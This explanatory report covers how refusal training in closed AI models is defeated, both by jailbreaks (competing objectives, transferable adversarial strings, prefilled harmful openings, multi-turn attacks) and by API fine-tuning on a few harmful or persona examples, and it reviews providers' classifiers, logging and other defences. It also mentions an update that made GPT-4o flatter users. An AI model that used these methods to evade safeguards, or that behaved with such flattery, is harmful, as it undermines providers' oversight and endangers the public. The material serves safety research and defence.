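# Closed AI models behind an API: how refusal training is defeated, and what providers can do about it

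## What the provider of a closed model controls, and what refusal training does

A large language model produces text by calculating with a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. The company that trains a model can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own computers and sell only access. Models kept this way are called closed-weight, and they include Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models. Customers use them through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

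Some of the information in these models could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Providers therefore train the models to decline dangerous requests, which is called refusal training. It works most of the time, but users can get around it in two ways. One is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model or its safeguards to allow what they should block. The other is to train the model further on their own data, which some providers have sold as a service. Both are possible because the dangerous information remains in the model after refusal training.

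The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out seven levels of access to AI models, from a model that no outsider can use to one published with its training data and code and no limits on use. It counts four of the seven as closed, including the level at which customers can have the provider train the model further for them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo that decision.

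### One request, from the customer's software to the answer

Suppose a company has built a tutoring application on one of Anthropic's Fable models, the most capable it offers to the general public. When a student types a question, the application adds its own instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps a file, and sends it all to the provider's servers.

There, classifiers check the bundle. These are smaller automated systems that label text as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A sentence in an uploaded document can therefore trigger a block even though the student never typed it.

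A classifier can stop the request before the model has written anything, or cut the answer off partway. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer's software then receives an ordinary response with a refusal marker and usually a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The software should discard any partial text. It can send the same request to another Claude model, or the customer can set up the API to do so automatically. Depending on the policy area, the request goes to a less capable model or gets no answer. Anthropic charges for some of these refusals to make large-scale probing of its safeguards more expensive, but only in areas where it measures few false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks).

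OpenAI's safeguards depend more on who is asking. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk and can hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If the customer attaches an identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest. An organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access to the model, usually after seven days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer check, activation classifiers, which read the model's internal calculations as it generates text and can intervene before an unsafe answer is complete.

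All of this happens outside the model. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline, by writing that it will not help. The two kinds of refusal may look much the same to the student, but they are separate obstacles for an attacker, because a prompt that gets past refusal training may still trip a classifier.

The provider still has a record of the exchange after it sends the answer. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, with a temporary exemption for some eligible business customers. It says in *Covered Models* that it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

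### Back through the making of the model

A provider first chooses what text to train the model on. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Providers already filter this material. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in its training data. A model's abilities depend on the text it is trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example that a model trained on virology papers might be better able to assist with harmful biology.

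In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in this text from the ones before it. To predict well, it has to pick up facts, methods and styles of argument. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training comes later, as part of the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

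Testers then attack the model and its safeguards, and the provider fixes the weaknesses they find. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that unblock a wide range of harmful requests. At release, the provider also decides which users get which version of the model. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the two share one underlying model and that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

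The table below follows these stages and shows what becomes of the provider's powers if it publishes the weights.

| Stage | What the provider of a closed model can do | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training text and pretraining | Leave dangerous material out | The gap in knowledge remains, but others can train the model on the missing text |
| Refusal training | Teach the model to decline, and retrain it when new jailbreaks appear | Anyone with the skill can train the refusals away |
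| Testing | Look for weaknesses before and after launch, and repair them for everyone | Repairs reach only the users who install them |
| Release | Choose the customers, vary the safeguards, withdraw the model | No recall of existing copies |
| Serving | Screen, delay, reroute or block requests | Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model |
| Logging | Search for misuse across requests and close accounts | The developer no longer sees how people use the model |

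Publishing a model's weights removes the most control in the bottom rows of the table. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host of a running model can take steps such as limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse or shutting the model down, but it can't do any of these to copies that people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025. Websites that host open models can delete a dangerous one, which stops many casual users, but people who already have a copy keep it.

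A provider has these powers only as long as the weights stay private. A thief who copied them would have an open-weight model more capable than most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### What refusal training changes

A pretrained model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. It continues a prompt with text that resembles its training data, so it might well answer a question about explosives.

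Developers begin to change this by collecting requests and pairing each with the answer they want, such as help for an ordinary request or a polite refusal for a dangerous one. They then train the model on these pairs in much the same way as in pretraining, which makes the words of a refusal more probable after a dangerous request.

Examples cover only so many situations, so the next step uses judgments. The model writes several answers to the same request and people say which they prefer. In the textbook form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score, *r*. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores, under a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution to that problem has a simple form:

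new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(*r*/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. In a hypothetical case, the model initially complies with a certain harmful request 90% of the time, and declining scores 7β higher than complying. Since e^7 is about 1,100, the odds shift from 9 to 1 in favour of complying to roughly 120 to 1 against, and the model now complies less than 1% of the time.

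That is a large change in behaviour, but it only reweights answers the model could already give. No finite score reduces the probability of the harmful answer to zero, and the procedure does not target the facts the model would use to write it. In this sense, refusal training changes which answer is likely and leaves the model's knowledge largely intact, although real training only approximates the formula and may disturb some of that knowledge.

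Providers have added to basic refusal training. In adversarial training, developers write jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly, which helps against the attacks they have thought of. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and reports that this helps them follow its written policies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to be more conservative with users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

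That last addition responds to a difficulty that no amount of training removes. Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A public health official and someone planning an attack might ask about the weak points in a country's biological defences in identical words, and the people who rate the answers see only those words.

### Changing the input, or changing the weights

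In a jailbreak, the attacker rewords the request or surrounds it with other text until the model treats it as something it should answer. The weights don't change, so other customers still get the same model with the same refusals, and the attacker has to get past the provider's classifiers with every message. This is why a universal jailbreak worries providers more than one that works for a single question. OpenAI estimates that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and if each exchange needs a new jailbreak, the attacker needs much more effort and the quality of the work falls.

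API fine-tuning lets a customer change a model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer then sends requests to that copy. If the training weakens the copy's refusals, they are weaker for every later request, with no special prompting. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) concluded from experiments on two models that such training mostly removes the guardrails and exposes behaviour that was already there. The models carried out particular harmful tasks that the researchers had not trained them on, which is good evidence that the refusals had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it.

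The Stanford brief also argued that fine-tuning through an API brings the risk of a closed model close to that of an open one. That is fair for refusal training alone, but it omits the provider's other controls. The provider can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned copy, screen its answers, delete it, or stop selling the service. OpenAI has closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027.

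### Attack success rate and uplift

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under that attack. Suppose a model answers 4 of 200 harmful requests when a tester asks directly, and 130 when the tester uses a jailbreak. The rate is 2% without the jailbreak and 65% with it.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how the tester counts, and just as much on what the tester attacks. If an attack works on 5% of tries and each try is independent, an attacker who may try 15 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluation on the model without the classifiers that protect the real service, so the result is useful for judging refusal training but is weak evidence of what a customer could extract. Models also usually comply with some harmful requests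 without any jailbreak. Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, working as a coding agent without the extra safeguards of its products, 61 requests for things like malware, ten times each, and it refused 84.3% of the time. On a matching set of sensitive but permitted requests, it helped 98.9% of the time. A test of refusals needs this second set because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to customers.

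A success rate also counts all harmful answers equally. If a jailbroken model recites a paragraph from a chemistry textbook, the attack counts as a success, even though the attacker could have found the same information in a library. Safety depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond the other tools that person has. Providers base their thresholds on uplift. Anthropic applies its stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. OpenAI distinguishes help to novices from help to experts. It worries more about repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which it thinks an attacker would probably need, than about one bad answer.

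Uplift is much harder to measure than a success rate because it requires judging what people could do without the model, which changes over time. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic gives a low score for "capability gain" when widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do what the jailbroken model does. By that standard, the same leaked answer matters less as freely downloadable models improve, and a provider's safeguards matter most for capabilities those models lack.

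A provider can try to keep that extra ability out of the wrong hands in three ways. Refusal training makes the model unlikely to use its dangerous knowledge. Serving-time screening uses classifiers to check requests, answers or the model's internal activity, and can block the answer. The provider can also remove knowledge before release, either by filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the material or by suppressing it afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. OpenAI's description of its defences against cyber abuse lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection of misuse, but doesn't mention removal. A model that had never learned how to find flaws in software would be no use to the people who repair them.

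## Why prompts can defeat refusal training: research from 2023 to 2026

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so the model has to decline however a customer words the request. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, users began sharing prompts that got around its refusals. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons such prompts work, and later researchers still start from their account.

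### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

Wei and colleagues called the first reason "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. To refuse, the model would have to ignore a harmless-looking instruction or write something that would almost never follow such a prompt in its pretraining data, so it sometimes answers instead.

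In the earlier hypothetical example, reinforcement learning cut the model's odds of complying by a factor of about 1,100. If an unusual prompt would have made those odds 100,000 to 1 before refusal training, the same reduction would still leave them at about 90 to 1. Wei and colleagues think the problem comes from the training objective, which rewards the model for staying close to its earlier version as well as for being safe.

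Their second reason is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. Pretraining text includes obscure formats, many languages and codes, while safety training uses fewer and more ordinary examples. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

To test these ideas, the researchers tried 30 ways of prompting on models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, starting with 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best single jailbreak for each model raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and at least one method worked on each model for every request. The researchers then tried the three strongest methods on 317 new requests.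 At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. The researchers counted any answer that was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

The best evidence for competing objectives comes from an experiment in which the researchers took two of their simpler attacks and changed only the part meant to create the conflict. GPT-4 answered 22% and 25% of the requests under the original versions, but 6% and none under the altered ones. If unusual wording alone had confused the model, the altered versions should have worked about as well.

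The results also suggest that neither training against known attacks nor making models more capable is enough to protect them. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained to resist harmful role play, and it resisted every role-play attack in the test, even refusing a harmless request presented that way, but other methods still worked. Greater capability can also create new weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, could not understand requests written in a certain text encoding, while GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third of the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter cannot detect harmful requests in text it cannot decode.

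They could not inspect either company's training data, so their support for both explanations is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports more such support for mismatched generalisation, from tests that combined attacks a model could resist one at a time. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for many failures as poorly understood.

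### Adversarial text that carries over between models

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that a program could find them. The program used open models' weights to search for strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

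This mattered to providers because private weights should make such a search much harder. An attacker who can't see inside a model has to learn from its answers, and the provider may notice an account that sends thousands of strange prompts. But if an attack found on one model also works on another, the attacker can do most of the work on a downloaded model and contact the provider only to use the result. A provider's exposure therefore depends partly on models that other companies publish. The provider can block a string it knows about, but the attacker can run the search again and find another.

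The problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. In September 2026, a guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* said that jailbreaks researchers had found on small open-weight models transferred directly to frontier systems.

### Training that changes mostly the first words

Attacks as different as a role-play prompt and a string of computer-generated text might exploit the same weakness. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that refusal training mostly changes the beginning of an answer, and that many attacks succeed by getting the model past that point.

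Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, began its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The base version of the model, which had gone through pretraining but no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with a refusal phrase and letting it continue cut that rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could get good results just by making those opening words more likely.

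To find out whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the base and trained models one token at a time. They gave both the same harmful request and the same harmful answer, and looked at what each model predicted at every position in that answer. Let *p*(*v*) be the trained model's probability that the next token is *v*, given the request and the answer so far, and let *q*(*v*) be the base model's. The difference at that position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

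D = sum over all tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) × ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a helpful answer. If the base model gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the trained model 99% and 1%, the divergence is about 2.2. If, further into the answer, the base model gives two tokens 20% and 80%, and the trained model 22% and 78%, the divergence is about 0.001.

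In the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues examined, the trained model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much less after that. So once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted the rest much as the base model would have. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

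Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once an answer has begun differently. People who write example answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model itself produces, so if these nearly always open with a refusal, the model almost never gets a low score for what it would have written after a different opening. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token, so training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor.

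This fits well with the idea of competing objectives. A prompt that makes a refusal an unnatural way to begin targets the opening words, where safety training was concentrated. Once the model has begun without refusing, it tends to continue with the answer. Automated searches like Zou and colleagues' usually target the opening too, by making the model more likely to begin by agreeing.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model to break off harmful answers and refuse. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came directly after the request, and in the rest it came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep it useful. The table gives the attack success rates they measured before and after this extra training.

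| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-optimised text, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings for sampling answers, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied settings for sampling answers, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

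The new version was only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison, graders preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% for the original. But the optimised text still worked on nearly one request in five, and further training on harmful examples could still undo the refusals. The experiment used one small open model that had already finished its safety training, so it can't show how a frontier model would respond if its developer used examples like the experiment's from the start.

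Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers trained three models in stages and measured how strongly this suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as under a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal signals of harm become clearer further into a harmful answer, although researchers can read them well only at certain inserted markers. A model may therefore continue an answer while its internal signals mark the text as harmful, and a defence can use those signals to stop it.

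### A wrapper around the knowledge

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects a model's underlying abilities, rather than what it is likely to write. They used artificial tasks defined by exact rules, which make it easier to check what a model has learned and whether later training changes it.

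Fine-tuning rarely altered the models' underlying abilities. The models usually learned a small addition, which the researchers called a wrapper, that made an ability appear changed or lost. When the researchers trained a model further on a task that needed the hidden ability, it came back within a few training steps. If refusals in commercial models work the same way, a customer could remove them by accident while fine-tuning for an unrelated task.

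Artificial tasks are very different from virology, and wrappers in a large commercial model may be messier, but evidence from real systems also suggests that refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge intact. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that its best jailbreaks produced forbidden information about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. If refusal training had damaged the knowledge, the jailbroken answers would probably have been noticeably worse.

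### How hard jailbreaks are to find now

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing, in which the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. But the effort required rose sharply for some of them. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

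That comparison comes from one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Xander Davies (2025), who works on AISI's jailbreak testing, reported that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI also found that capability, measured by scores on a hard science test, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This agrees with Wei and colleagues' doubts about scale. AISI attributes the gains in resistance to the work companies had put into defences.

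Testers still found universal jailbreaks in 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but AISI expected further searching to find similar attacks. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that was enough for some non-biological requests in 2025, which suggests that companies have extended strong protection to cyber misuse, though the models and tests differ. The time experts need may also become a less useful measure of protection, because in February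 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four companies' models for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The researchers assembled attacks from known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-guided ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

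Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that the same method would cost more than $14,000 for either of the other two models, if such a jailbreak exists. But Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which a determined attacker would probably use. That may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol passed their test even though AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. By the time of the test, OpenAI had also patched the attacks that AISI reported.

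### Could better refusal training close the gap?

Much of the early evidence comes from models that answered immediately, while newer models often reason in writing first. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policy, and have it work out a suitable response. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train a model on the reasoning and the answer, usually adding reinforcement learning afterward. The trained model should recall and apply the policy without seeing it.

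There are good reasons to expect this to help. A model that first works out what a disguised request means may recognise it even if no training example looked like it, which addresses mismatched generalisation. Its decision no longer depends on a few opening words. The safeguard also draws on the model's intelligence, as Wei and colleagues had recommended.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models in conversations where the attacker could keep trying. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate by about 45 percentage points, with everything else unchanged. OpenAI reports that new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. OpenAI also says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, so the company did not simply make it more cautious.

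However, training a model to reason about safety does not remove its older behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used larger reasoning models to train six smaller ones in this way. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had produced a harmful answer produced a safe one more than half the time. The harmful answers were also closer, in the model's internal representations, to the model before this training. Choosing the answer least like the old model cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but somewhat reduced performance in mathematics and general knowledge. These were small open models trained on other models' reasoning, so the result is more a warning about the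 method than a measurement of frontier systems.

Cisco found a smaller gap between single-message and multi-turn attacks on stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 2.19% of harmful requests when the attacker could send only one message and 11.16% when the attacker could continue the conversation. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.74% and 24.68%.

Better refusal training has made attacks harder, and figures from 2023 greatly understate what the best current models can resist. It is less clear how much of the improvement in real services comes from the training. AISI credits deliberative alignment alongside real-time monitoring and faster repair of reported jailbreaks, and FAR.AI credits layered defences for the two strongest results in its comparison. An expert who needs seven hours to break such a service has had to defeat all of its layers. OpenAI considers no single safeguard sufficient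 against determined or adaptive misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*.

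## Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API: the 2023 experiment

In August 2023, OpenAI began selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Within two months, researchers had used the service to remove most of the model's refusals.

### What customers could do

OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* suggested uses such as making the model always reply in German, keep its answers short or match a company's tone. The customer uploaded a file of example conversations, each with background instructions, a user's message and the answer the model should give. OpenAI checked the file for unsafe material, then trained a copy of the model on it without giving the customer the weights. The customer controlled only one training setting, the number of passes through the data.

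Training cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, so three passes through a 100,000-token file cost $2.40. Customers then paid for each request to the fine-tuned model.

### Three kinds of training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether refusals would survive this kind of training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers.

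The experiment used three kinds of training data. The first was openly harmful and paired dangerous requests with answers that complied. The second was a set of only ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the model took on a new persona that put obedience first. The third was ordinary data that developers use to make models more helpful. It came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection for questions about images.

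To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited, and kept them separate from the training data. GPT-4 rated each of the model's answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), using the policy, the request and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
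|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 persona examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (ordinary, with images) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

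The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own background instructions, which the researchers also used in testing. With the persona's instructions but no training, neither model gave any answer that scored 5, so the instructions alone can't explain the result for the persona data.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama on ten examples took only five updates to its weights, whereas developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe. None of the training data triggered OpenAI's safeguards at the time, and the researchers told the company about their results before publishing them.

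GPT-4 was a reasonably reliable judge. Four of the researchers scored 400 answers themselves, and their ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4's (a rank correlation of 0.84). Agreement was only moderate on the exact score but strong on whether an answer was harmful at all. A second test, which used 520 public requests and a simple search for refusal phrases, gave similar results for the harmful and persona data. The effect of the Alpaca data was smaller in this test, and Llama complied with 5.2% of requests after training on it.

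The harmfulness rate, like other success rates, is a poor measure of uplift. The 11 prohibited uses ranged from malware and child abuse to political campaigning and personal financial advice, and Qi and colleagues acknowledged that they had not assessed how much harm the answers could do in practice.

### Why ten examples were enough

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. In the experiment, it did so by reducing this quantity:

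loss = sum over all examples of −ln(probability of the example answer, given the instructions and the request)

Since the tokens' probabilities multiply, the loss is a sum over tokens, and the least probable tokens contribute most. Suppose the model gives the first word of a harmful answer a 1% chance, because it would normally refuse, and gives each later word 80%. The first word adds about 4.6 to the loss and each later word about 0.2. The first word also gets the largest gradient, because the gradient that raises a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.99 for the first word and 0.20 for each of the others. If refusal training mostly changed an answer's opening words, as later work found, fine-tuning on harmful answers acts most strongly on those same words.

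Fine-tuning also doesn't have to teach the model much, because the model could already write the answer. In the earlier hypothetical example, refusal training lowered the log-odds of complying by 7, and fine-tuning only has to raise them again.

This also explains how the persona data could work without harmful content. The examples made the model more likely to begin by agreeing, and once it had, it could complete the answer.

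Tests of general ability support this account. On a standard benchmark scored out of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell only from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. The persona and Alpaca versions lost more ability, scoring 6.62 and 6.68. The model trained on harmful examples also improved on some legal tasks. When asked for court cases relevant to a copyright question, the original model invented hypothetical ones and the fine-tuned model cited real ones. Ten or a hundred harmful conversations are unlikely to have taught it case law, so it probably had that knowledge already.

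In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use experiments on newer open models to suggest a possible reason why training on a few requests weakens refusals on unrelated subjects. They measured how sensitive a Llama model's answers were to small changes in its weights. In each part of the model, they looked at the 64 combinations of weight changes with the largest effects. For refusals, the most powerful combination accounted for 49% of their total effect on average, compared with 27% for science questions. If refusals on many subjects depend on the same few combinations, a small update that disturbs them will weaken all of those refusals together.

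Guo and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to reverse. After training on 100 ordinary examples had broken a model's refusals, training on ten examples of refusals brought its attack success rate back to zero. In one Llama model, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. The model must still have been able to recognise most of the harmful requests, since an apology doesn't indicate which requests are dangerous. In another version, the apology cut the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

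### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's refusals less than fine-tuning on harmful examples does, but in one way it is harder for a provider to deal with. A provider can look for signs that someone wants a harmful model, such as harmful examples in the data they upload. It won't find any when a company fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions, because the company means no harm and its data contains nothing objectionable.

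The company may not notice either. Qi and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot for high-school students. Its developer would test whether it taught well, but might assume that it still refused what the original model refused.

More recent work has found the same problem in specialised models. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems also weakened refusals in two open models, though less than training on harmful data did.

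Guo and colleagues tested whether a provider could prevent the damage by removing the few ordinary examples that cause it. They fine-tuned three versions of a Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. Attack success rates still rose above 50% in every version. With 100 random examples, the rates reached between 63% and 83%.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) investigated why fine-tuning weakens refusals. They trained a small Llama model on ordinary questions, once with the dataset's answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers weakened its refusals far less. This suggests that refusals suffer when the training text differs from what the model would have written, which is a problem for customers who pay for fine-tuning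 to get different answers.

The training method also makes a large difference. When Guo and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary examples, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, a common method that trains far fewer parameters, the attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. The provider of a fine-tuning service chooses the method, so it can limit accidental damage in a way that the publisher of an open model cannot.

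Even a customer who tests whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals could be misled. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A small change in a single test may therefore be due to chance.

### How close does this bring closed models to open ones?

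Qi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones, though they noted that providers of closed models have more ways to respond. In their 2024 policy brief for Stanford HAI, they went further, writing that customers can fine-tune most closed models just like open ones, "resulting in the same risks".

Keeping the weights private did not protect GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, it lost more of them than Llama did. The closed model was arguably also more useful to an attacker, who could pay a small sum to use a model without refusals that was more capable than what Meta was giving away. Even after training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.46 for general ability, compared with 6.86 for Llama-2-70b-chat, a much larger model than the Llama in the experiment.

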